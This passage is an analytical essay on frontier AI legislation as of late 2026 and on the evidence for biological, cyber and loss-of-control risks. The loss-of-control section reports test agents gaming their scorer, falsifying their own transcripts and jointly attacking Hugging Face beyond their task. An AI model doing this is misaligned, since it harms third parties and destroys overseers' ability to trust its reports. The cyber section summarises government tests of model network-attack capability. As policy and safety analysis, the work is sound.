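A compute threshold therefore depends on a forecast that dangerous abilities will appear first in models above it. The EU lets the Commission change its threshold in case this forecast is wrong. The FRONTIER Act would let an official raise its thresholds, but the sponsors' summary mentions no power to lower them. Without that power, the official could exempt large models that proved harmless but couldn't extend the law to dangerous models trained with less compute.

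Tests based on money have different gaps. The AI Kill Switch Act counts training costs at cloud prices, so reaching its $100 million threshold will take more operations whenever computing gets cheaper. The FRONTIER Act puts its heavier duties on companies with both high revenue and high spending, so a laboratory funded by investors and without revenue would be exempt from those duties however much it spent. But these tests do protect small firms. Salib points out that very few startups have nine-figure computing budgets, and that those that do can probably afford to write and follow a safety plan.

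### The federal proposals in December 2026

Reps. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. It would require every developer of a model above 10²⁶ operations to publish a report on each new model's capabilities and risks when releasing it, and to report critical safety incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for a yearly audit. If its revenue exceeded $5 billion and its AI spending exceeded $10 billion, it would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a licensed outside body with continuous access to its records.

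The bill counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could foreseeably contribute to 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The model would have to do this by helping somebody make a weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control. Help with a weapon counts only if it is "not otherwise publicly available", which limits that part of the definition to marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what existing tools allow. Fines would reach $1 million per violation per day.

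Trahan's rewrite of the bill would let stronger state laws stand, expand incident reporting, and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Lau and colleagues base this account on Politico's reporting. A week after Trahan's outline of 19 November, there was still no bill text.

Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act the same month. Like the MONITOR Act, it includes a power to block dangerous models. Senator Mark Warner had used the same name in July for a plan to have the National Institute of Standards and Technology lead AI model testing. His version would also ban software meant to bypass AI safety controls, Crowell & Moring note.

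The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar, goes much further. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Barrett (2026), *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. Companies would have to suspend work on advanced AI until regulators had set safety requirements, and the government could break up companies that disobeyed. Sanders plans to bring the bill back in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

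### Ranking the duties by how much they depend on a prediction

Fear of a future disaster motivates all of these laws, so in one sense they all rest on forecasts. They differ in how much prediction is needed to apply them, and the table is ordered from least to most.

| Duty | What somebody has to predict | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Almost nothing, since the company need only publish its plan and test results | State laws, EU, FRONTIER Act |
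| Incident reporting | Nothing if an event triggers the report; something if a rise in risk does | State laws, EU, FRONTIER Act, AI Kill Switch Act |
| Audits | Little if the auditor checks that a company followed its plan; a lot if the auditor judges whether the plan is good enough | Illinois, FRONTIER Act |
| Power to halt a model | Whether one particular model is about to cause grave harm | EU, FRONTIER Act, AI Kill Switch Act |
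| Licensing | Whether each new model or company will be safe enough to allow | American AI Security Act (in effect), National AI Charter Act |
| Prohibition | Whether a whole class of future systems will stay too dangerous, whatever safeguards people invent | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |

The enacted American laws are in the top three rows, so the critics' complaint about speculative fears applies more to why states passed these laws than to what they require. The complaint applies more strongly to the EU's duty to mitigate systemic risks, and most strongly to bills that Congress has not passed. The order of the rows is approximate, because the wording of a duty can move it up or down.

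### Disclosure and incident reports

A company that thinks catastrophe very unlikely can say so in its safety plan and still comply. If the danger turned out to be imaginary, the company would have wasted some staff time. A regulator has to rely on forecasts when deciding what a plan must contain, as the FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary to do within 180 days. A rule that every developer must run one named test depends on the prediction that this test will catch the danger that matters.

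Schuett and colleagues would avoid that assumption at first. They recommend starting mainly with broad principles, such as a duty to develop models safely, overseeing closely how companies apply them, and moving towards specific rules as knowledge improves. They argue that the risks are poorly understood and that developers are best placed to invent safety practices, but that developers' incentives do not match the public interest. The drawback of broad principles is vagueness. Kevin Frazier, a critic of the RAISE Act, objected to words like "appropriate" and "unreasonable", and Salib replied that every law has such terms. Salib is right about laws in general, but "unreasonable risk" is harder to apply to an unprecedented disaster than to a badly maintained staircase, where a court can look at earlier falls.

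Incident reports mostly concern things that have already happened. The FRONTIER Act lists four kinds of critical safety incident: theft of a model's weights (the file of its parameters) or unauthorised access to them, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows increased catastrophic risk. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that three of the four require no harm. The July breach would probably have counted as a loss of control, since *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, describes two OpenAI models as having escaped. The FRONTIER Act would have given OpenAI 72 hours to report it. The June draft allowed 15 days, as the AI Kill Switch Act still does.

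The fourth kind of incident does involve a forecast, because somebody has to decide whether a deception shows that catastrophe has become more likely. Large developers must also report catastrophic risks from their models, including models they use only internally, and this requires a forecast too. A separate House bill, described in PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), would require reports on dangerous capabilities. Those reports would involve less guesswork, since a company can report what a model did in a test without estimating what would follow.

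Government can also collect such measurements itself. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests frontier models, to track the extent to which AI systems carry out AI research on their own. Congress would then have data on the trend if it later considered a limit on self-improvement.

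### Two kinds of audit

The FRONTIER Act provides for two different kinds of audit. The yearly compliance audit checks whether a company kept the commitments in its framework. If the company committed to test before release whether each model can help with biological weapons, the auditor can look for the test records and their dates.

The verification organisations would have to judge whether a very large developer had reduced the risk to an acceptable level, which the bill defines as enough mitigation that a model's "anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk". Suppose a verifier expects a model to bring $20 billion in benefits and fears a disaster costing $1 trillion. If the chance of disaster is 1 percent, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model passes, but at 3 percent the loss is $30 billion and it fails. No existing test can distinguish a 1 percent chance from a 3 percent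 chance for an event that has never happened. The bill, which its supporters describe as moderate, therefore makes approval depend on speculation in the fourth sense, where nobody can estimate the probability.

In practice, the verifiers may rely on a less exact test, such as whether a company's precautions match those of its competitors. King, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, praises the bill for leaving the technical standards out of the statute, because capabilities and good practice will both change. That is a sound reason for flexibility, but leaving the standards out also means that private firms hired by the developers would make the hardest prediction in the bill. This is presumably why the bill requires a yearly government report on whether the verifiers remain independent of the industry.

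### Halting a model

An official who halts a model has to predict harm, but only from one system, over a short period, and with evidence about that system. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning one that is present or impending. A verifier that saw such a risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. Defying an order could cost $10 million per violation per day.

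The bill also limits the damage from a mistaken forecast. A provisional order lasts 45 days and a final one 90, and the Secretary can renew it only on a new finding. The government has to justify the order at a hearing. A company with a harmless model might lose several months of sales, which is expensive but much less harmful than a permanent ban.

The imminence requirement also has a drawback. *Congress moves at tech pace* argues that under the bill the government could see a lot but "still only act on large events". The July breach killed nobody, and reported losses were far below $1 billion. Commerce would have learned of it within three days, but could have halted the models only if it found that something much worse was imminent.

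Descriptions of the AI Kill Switch Act differ on how much its shutdown power depends on prediction. Crowell & Moring write that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown when a system causes certain catastrophic incidents. Officials would then be responding to an event, and would need to predict only that more harm will follow. Lieu's office describes a power over systems that "could cause" catastrophic harm, under which officials could act on a prediction alone. The bill's other main provision requires companies to keep a working means of shutting down their own systems. This duty needs no forecast, because an inspector can test whether the shutdown works.

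### Licensing

Under a licensing law, a model stays off the market until officials approve it. They have to make a prediction about every model, including the harmless ones, and doubt counts against the developer. If the law instead gives the government a power to halt sales, a model can stay on the market until the government has justified removing it.

The American AI Security Act, which Reps. Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, comes close to licensing. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would give the National Security Agency access to a model before release, and the agency would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to look for abilities useful in cyberattacks or in biological, chemical or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing the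 model, but they could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. Khan found the same feature in a federal framework proposed in June, and concluded that such a review constrains companies only to the extent that the evaluator has the staff and tools to finish on time. The deadline protects companies from an indecisive regulator, but it also means that the models hardest to assess are the most likely to be released before the review is finished.

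Rep. Jayapal's National AI Charter Act would license companies as well as models. According to Broadband Breakfast, a company worth $1 billion or more would need Congress to approve its charter and reapprove it every ten years, and high-risk systems would have to pass safety tests in isolated government facilities. In approving a charter, Congress would be predicting how a company will behave for a decade, in a field where products change every few months.

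OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. President Trump's order of June 2026 instead provides for developers to give up to 30 days of early access voluntarily, and states that it authorises no compulsory licensing. Licensing need not always involve a new forecast. Driving examiners, for instance, apply a fixed test, and decades of accidents have shown them which mistakes matter on the road. Evaluators of frontier models have only a few years of tests and a handful of incidents to learn from.

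### Prohibition

A ban can be simple to apply once its definition is settled, but the legislature has to do all the forecasting in advance, by concluding that no safeguard will ever make what it bans acceptable. Sanders and Casar would make that judgement permanent. OpenAI has instead described raising limits on intelligence gradually as safety techniques improve, according to TechRadar, so that a mistaken forecast could be corrected. Rep. Ro Khanna plans a bill between the two, which would ban models capable of recursive self-improvement only until a set of federal safeguards is in place.

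Casar says people should ban AI "too powerful for humans to control", as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes him. Hardly anyone would want to release a system that really was beyond control, so the uncertainty is about which systems those are. Crowell & Moring list some of the bill's criteria: the ability to speed up AI research, to get into secured systems without permission, and to keep operating when a person tries to shut the system down. Laboratories can test for these capabilities, so the definition is less speculative than the word "superintelligence" suggests. But agents built on OpenAI's models met the second criterion in July. If any one criterion were enough, the ban would already cover existing models. If a system had to meet all of them, regulators might not know that the ban applied until somebody tried to shut the system down.

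## What evidence is there that AI systems have the feared capabilities?

Frontier AI laws cover three dangers: a model could help someone make a biological or similar weapon, carry out a cyberattack, or escape its developers' control. When legislators wrote the first frontier bills, in 2023 and 2024, all three were mostly predictions. The evidence has since grown unevenly, and it is strongest for cyberattacks. Government testers have seen a model take over a simulated company network from start to finish, and criminals use weaker models against real targets. The evidence for loss of control consists of one large incident and some simulated tests. The evidence on biological weapons is the hardest to interpret, because the best experiment found little benefit for beginners but used models that are now more than a year old.

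### Biological weapons: the first studies

Lawmakers soon heard about an early warning from a course at MIT. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha et al., 2023) describes how students without scientific training spent an hour testing whether chatbots could help a non-expert cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four potential pandemic pathogens and gave guidance on obtaining them. Soice and colleagues concluded that language models would make such pathogens widely accessible, "even to people with little or no laboratory training", as soon as somebody credibly identified them.

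The exercise had no control group of students given the same hour with a search engine, so it couldn't show how much the chatbots had added to what was already public (the marginal risk). In the same month, Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, called it an open question whether language models taught such subjects better than search engines did. Sandbrink thought that current or future models might, since they can combine many sources and point out things a user didn't know to ask about. For example, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo's attempts at a biological weapon may have failed partly because its lead scientist, a trained virologist, did not appreciate the difference between a bacterium and the toxin it produces.

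The first controlled studies came out in January 2024. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a study from the think tank RAND, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had teams plan biological attacks on paper, some with a language model and some without. Experts scored the plans for feasibility. The two groups' scores were statistically indistinguishable and none of the plans was viable, as the forum post *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism* notes.

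Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, drew attention to a group with a lot of language model experience, which RAND added partway through its study because some teams were struggling to get past the chatbots' safety features. The group's average score was almost double that of comparable teams. The RAND researchers took this to mean that a team's make-up mattered more than whether it had a model. It could also mean that most people at the time didn't know how to get much out of a chatbot, but one extra group is too few to tell.

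OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. Half of each group had GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half had only the internet. Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher out of 10 for accuracy than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, though with 100 participants the researchers could have detected only very large effects. They also found that dangerous material was easier to find on the internet than they had expected, which lowers the marginal risk from the model.

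When California's legislature debated SB 1047 later in 2024, the controlled studies gave it little reason to think that existing models helped much with biological weapons, so the case for the bill on this danger had to rest on a forecast about later models.

### A trial in a working laboratory

The early studies scored written answers, but a person can write a good plan without being able to carry it out. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested people in a laboratory. They recruited 153 volunteers, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience, and randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

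The volunteers worked without instruction in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks were a harmless stand-in for the steps needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers registered the trial in advance, and the people who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the companies' safety classifiers (automated filters for dangerous requests) were switched off.

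Four of the 77 volunteers with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). No single task showed a significant difference either, though growing cells came close, with 68.8 percent succeeding with AI and 55.3 percent without. Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in a statistical model they had not planned beforehand, and estimated that AI made a person about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are thus compatible with anything from AI lowering the success rate by about a quarter to AI more than doubling it.

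The interval is wide because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rate they saw, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so it can't rule out a moderate benefit. But of the 77 people given free access to the best models, an equipped laboratory and eight weeks, 73 failed to complete the core tasks. That counts against the prediction that chatbots would enable untrained people to do such work, at least with the models of mid-2025.

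The volunteers' records suggest some reasons. Models often recommended the wrong materials, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. People who used the models more heavily did no better at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to check this.

The organisers probably made success easier than it would be for an attacker by supplying the building, equipment and materials and simplifying some of the steps. But the volunteers had only four hours of training in using chatbots and couldn't use specialised biology models, which made success harder. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier pilot of this kind, which had only ten participants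 and also found no significant effect.

AI seems to help novices much more when the work takes place on a computer. Scale AI, which supplies training data and tests for AI, worked with SecureBio and university researchers on *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026). Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and they beat trained experts on several of the tests. The comparison with the 1.4 from Hong's laboratory is rough because the tasks and models differed, but it shows why a high score on a biology test can't replace a measurement of danger.

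### Newer models and expert users

Beginners have the most to learn from a model, but experienced biologists can spot its mistakes and ask better questions. Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of AI with experienced biologists. The available evidence comes mostly from planning exercises that developers run themselves and describe in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's tests and safeguards.

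Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports that, in the company's tests, biologists with PhDs scored 0.64 out of 1 on average when they used the model and 0.37 when they had only the internet. Even their best plans were not fully viable. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 concludes that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", though Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for help with novel weapons.

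Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that the company's models from 2025, such as Claude Opus 4, were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. Anthropic nonetheless switched on stronger protections against help with weapons when it released Opus 4, calling this a precaution. Those protections were aimed mainly at novices, and models of the Opus 4 series were among those that Hong's novices used without much benefit. A sceptic could fairly say that Anthropic was guarding against a danger that the later trial didn't confirm. However, Anthropic can no longer give the same assurance about its current models, and this new uncertainty concerns more skilled people and more capable models, which the trial did not cover.

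RAND's researchers have also become more worried. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) concluded that models could already guide motivated users towards a biological weapon. They relied on examples of guidance from models, so their conclusion shares some of the MIT exercise's weakness. Such examples can show that a model gives correct advice, but not that the advice would enable someone to succeed who would otherwise have failed.

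### Attempts at biological misuse

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes five cases of scientists using Claude for work that could support biological weapons. In one, a platform that disguised its users' location gave virologists access to Claude, and its developer later routed refused requests to a competitor's more permissive model. In another, a researcher spent weeks planning experiments on bird flu. Anthropic's filters had confined the researcher to its weakest models, which the company judged had given mainly clerical help. In a third, a user had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application on viruses of the smallpox family in about an hour. The last two cases concerned venoms and toxins, and the filters let most of that work through.

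Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists meant harm. Their research could lead to vaccines and drugs as well as weapons, and the company's report left open which purpose it served, as The New York Times notes in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* overstated the finding by reporting that the company said the cases "provide evidence of capability". In Anthropic's report, that phrase describes evaluations in controlled conditions, not the five cases.

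The cases are better evidence that scientists seek help from AI models than that the models make them more capable. Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity by institutions linked to adversarial states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. Several of the scientists in its five cases worked in state-supported programmes, and at least one seemed to already have the pathogen. They needed a model much less than a lone beginner would, and nobody has measured how much faster or better it made their work. Outsiders can't check this themselves because Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries.

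### Cyberattack: the government tests

No AI system could carry out a serious cyberattack when legislators drafted the first frontier AI bills. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested these cyber capabilities since 2023, writes in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the best models could barely complete beginner tasks as late as spring 2024.

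In the simpler of AISI's two main kinds of test, a model has to find a weakness in a computer system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. No model could do this at expert level before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 percent of attempts.

The second kind is a simulated network called a cyber range. AISI's first range has 32 steps, from initial scouting to control of a whole corporate network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports the results of AISI's May tests of a newer version. That version completed the first range in 6 of 10 attempts and a second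 range, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10.

With ten attempts each time, the rise from three successes to six could be luck. The longer trend is harder to dismiss. AISI tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a person. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that AISI's estimate of the doubling time fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. The newer estimate implies almost sixfold growth in a year, up from almost threefold. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster trend, though it was unclear whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

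Sceptics object that such tests are artificial, and AISI largely agrees. Its simulated networks had no active defenders, and setting off alarms had no consequences for the model. The testers also told the model to attack and gave it access to the network. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company systems once it has access to them, and that nobody yet knows whether it could defeat good defences. That claim is much narrower than some warnings about AI and hacking, but small, weakly defended systems are common, and AISI expects more models to acquire the same abilities.

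In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability under its safety framework, the first of its models to reach that level. OpenAI both wrote and applied the framework, so the rating is weaker evidence than a test by an outside body. The rating also describes what the model can do, not any damage it has done.

### Cyberattack: what criminals and spies have done

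AI-assisted attacks on real organisations already happen. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Its September report then described some of the more serious operations, including one in which a group of suspected Russian spies used Claude to automate much of its work against more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group stole a database with over 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

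Criminals whom Anthropic links to the extortion group ShinyHunters broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They also captured more than 2,100 sets of login credentials in roughly 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. None of the attackers in the cyber cases in Anthropic's report used the company's most capable models. Known misuse therefore lags behind what the best models can do in tests.

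These cases show that cyber harm is real, but not how much of it is due to AI. Extortion groups stole data on a large scale before they had language models, and nobody can observe what the same criminals would have achieved without Claude. Anthropic argues that individuals can now run campaigns that used to need a skilled team. The speed of some of the thefts makes this plausible, but it is the company's assessment of its own logs.

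It is also unclear whether frontier laws are meant to cover attacks like these. The FRONTIER Act counts a cyberattack towards catastrophic risk only if a model acts without meaningful human oversight. In Anthropic's cases, the attackers chose the targets and looked through what the agents had stolen, and a court might well find that this was meaningful oversight.

### Loss of control: the Hugging Face intrusion

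In 2023 and 2024, warnings about loss of control rested on arguments about future systems, because a model that could barely complete a beginner's hacking exercise could not break out of its developer's network. That changed with the Hugging Face breach of July 2026.

Two people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the incident on OpenAI's premises. Their account is in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). On 8 July OpenAI began a series of hacking tests with tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Errors in the test made some tasks impossible. Agents given those tasks started looking for ways to cheat, and in doing so they discovered one another.

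About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days on a message board that nobody had authorised. They divided up the work of fooling the program that scored the test, and one agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Some risked their own scores to gather information for the rest. On 11 July the effort grew into an attack by about 700 agents on the company Hugging Face. METR believes they were mainly looking for clues to how the scoring worked. The agents had worked out the answers early on, but expected the scorer to check how they had got them. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built that check.

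The agents also looked for ways to alter the transcripts of their own actions. METR found small falsifications in about 7 percent of the transcripts it examined. This matters beyond the one incident because developers rely on transcripts to find out what their agents have done.

Several of OpenAI's own choices and mistakes contributed. The test contained impossible tasks, and the agents shared software that did not keep them apart. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models were running with reduced safeguards, and the one that drove most of the activity was for internal research only. This configuration explains how the agents were able to attack but not why so many did, though sceptics can reasonably say that a misconfigured test is a poor guide to how products behave. METR found that some agents recognised in their written reasoning that the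 attack was outside their task but joined it anyway. At least one called the activity malicious and stayed out, according to the LessWrong edition of the investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*. A developer's control over its models also has to hold when its staff make mistakes.

The incident falls well short of the loss of control that people fear most, in which a system resists shutdown or spreads beyond its developer's reach. The agents were trying to score well on a test, and their attack wound down after many of their runs ended on 12 July. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, nevertheless calls it "a major warning shot" and possibly the last. The claim that it may be the last is a forecast and has less support than the claim that it was a major warning.

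The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that AISI has since seen related behaviour in a simulation where models could tamper with software that other organisations depend on. An early version of Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, although nobody had asked for this and the targets lay outside the assigned task. The testers had switched off OpenAI's cyber filters, so the figures don't show how often a public user would see this. They do suggest that the July behaviour was not limited to one badly built test, and that the more capable model was more prone to it.

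### Developers as judges of their own models

Much of this evidence comes from companies that sell the models. They have reasons to exaggerate, since a dangerous model sounds powerful, and reasons to understate the danger, since a frightening result may bring delays and regulation. It is therefore hard to guess which way their evidence is biased, and independent tests are the best way to check their claims. For example, Anthropic's claim that Mythos was too powerful for general release could have been marketing, but AISI's results gave it a good deal of support.

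After something has gone wrong, investigators depend on a company's cooperation in other ways. METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, which METR estimated was worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. It also acknowledges keeping in mind that a harsh report might discourage other companies from letting investigators in.

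The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, far more than three people could read in six days on site, and they gave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. The exact counts may therefore be slightly off, but this seems unlikely to overturn the main finding, since OpenAI itself confirms that its models broke into Hugging Face.

A commenter on LessWrong objected to OpenAI's terms and wanted investigators to have the kind of access and editorial independence that US government transport accident investigators have. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI still had not disclosed everything about the attack. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside researchers to have more access in future investigations,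 so that they can run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Without this access, they can describe what agents did but can't say much about what in the training led to it.

### Which dangers are still speculative, and in what sense

None of the incidents reported by December 2026 came near the 50 deaths or serious injuries, or the $1 billion in damage, that the American laws use to define a catastrophe. By that standard, all three dangers are speculative in the first sense, but they differ from one another in the other three senses.

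| Danger | Has the harm occurred? | Does the capability exist? | Has anyone tested the path to harm? | Can anyone estimate the probability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | No | In part: models do well on computer-based tasks and help experts plan | For novices with 2025 models, who gained little; not for experts or newer models | Only with a large share of judgement |
| Cyberattack | Yes on a smaller scale, with people in charge | Yes, against weakly defended systems | In part, through real break-ins | Not for a billion-dollar attack |
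| Loss of control | One break-in, far below the legal figures | In part: agents have left a test environment and coordinated an attack | Hardly at all | No |

For biological weapons, the largest gap is between knowing how to make one and being able to do it. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* tries to bridge this gap with a model that uses past cases, expert opinion and the record of comparable events to convert test results into an estimate of risk. One scenario assumes that AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also helps them plan an attack. No published trial has shown an effect of that size. Hong's volunteers, who were mostly still undergraduates, did 1.4 points worse with AI on the core tasks, a difference that could easily be chance. Such a model is useful because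 it makes its assumptions visible, but its estimate can't be more certain than those assumptions.

Attackers already use AI to help steal data. A billion-dollar cyberattack by AI agents acting alone is still a projection, and whether one happens depends on how well the targets defend themselves.

Whether AI systems have shown the feared capability depends most on definition in the case of loss of control. In July 2026, agents left the environment their developer had set for them and attacked a third party, which counts as loss of control under one definition. If the term means that people can't stop a system at all, there is no known case. Researchers have little evidence for judging whether the first kind of event makes the second more likely.

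## How much evidence should lawmakers have before they act?

Lawmakers need less evidence for a law that imposes a light burden and is easy to repeal than for one that is burdensome or permanent. Most people in this dispute accept this, whether they call for "evidence-based" AI policy or distrust the phrase. They disagree about what can count as evidence of a disaster that has never happened, and about how much harm to risk while waiting for better evidence.

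### The case for a high standard

In September 2024, seventeen academics, mostly computer scientists, published the best-known appeal for evidence, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024). They wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard". They feared that a major law might do more harm than good if legislators didn't clearly understand the risks.

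They thought the models of the time might not be capable of devastating harm, but they expected much more powerful and riskier ones soon. They therefore wanted an early warning system that combined laboratory tests with reports of real misuse.

Bommasani and colleagues did not define either of their key phrases. A permanent ban on a class of AI is clearly highly committal and a duty to publish a safety plan is not, but yearly audits could be classed either way. They were more specific about compute thresholds, finding no solid evidence for the numbers in President Biden's order and the EU AI Act. The tenfold gap between those numbers suggests that neither was based on a measurement of danger.

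The International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may impose useless or unnecessary rules, and one that waits for strong evidence may leave people unprotected. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, acknowledged both dangers when he vetoed SB 1047.

### Marginal risk

Bommasani and colleagues want researchers to study the marginal risk of AI models, meaning the risk they add beyond existing technology. If a search engine gives the same dangerous advice as a chatbot, restricting the chatbot achieves little.

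In a 2024 paper on models whose weights anyone can download, Kapoor, Bommasani and others set out six steps for assessing marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what already exists. The analyst names the threat, works out how serious it already is without the model, and checks what defences exist. The analyst then gathers evidence of the added risk, asks how hard it would be to defend against, and states the remaining assumptions and uncertainties.

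For biological weapons, the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues provides evidence for the fourth step, though only for beginners using models from 2025. It provides none for the fifth, because the trial had no defenders. A plan that succeeds in a laboratory stocked by researchers could fail if, for example, a company that sells synthetic DNA refused a suspicious order.

The need to understand marginal risk can also become a reason to do nothing. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who would keep to existing rules until the marginal risks of AI are understood. The paper points out that any forecast of future marginal risk is somewhat speculative. A legislator who applied Casado's condition literally could therefore never prepare for a model that doesn't exist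 yet.

The result also depends on the baseline. Suppose 5 percent of beginners can complete a dangerous task with a search engine, and each of five successive models raises the figure by 2 percentage points. A regulator who compares each model with the one before it and objects only to increases of 3 points or more will approve all five, although together they triple the success rate to 15 percent. The FRONTIER Act's exception for publicly available help may have this problem, since a court might have to decide whether the exception covers advice from last year's models.

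### When does a law pay for itself?

A simple formula shows how much probability a law needs. Suppose a law costs society C dollars a year. It pays for itself on average if

p × r × L > C

where p is the yearly probability of the harm, r is the share of that risk the law removes, and L is the loss if the harm happens. The break-even probability is therefore C ÷ (r × L).

In a hypothetical example, a disaster would cost $100 billion. A law requiring safeguards would remove 10 percent of the risk and cost $200 million a year, so it would break even if the annual probability of the disaster were 2 percent, or one every 50 years on average. A disclosure law would remove only 2 percent of the risk but cost $10 million a year, so it would break even at 0.5 percent, or one every 200 years. The disclosure law needs only a quarter of the probability because it prevents a fifth as much harm at a twentieth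 of the cost.

Now suppose four experts give estimates of p that span several orders of magnitude.

| Expert's estimate of p | Average yearly loss the safety law prevents (cost: $200 million) | Average yearly loss the disclosure law prevents (cost: $10 million) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1 billion | $200 million |
| 1% | $100 million | $20 million |
| 0.1% | $10 million | $2 million |
| 0.01% | $1 million | $0.2 million |

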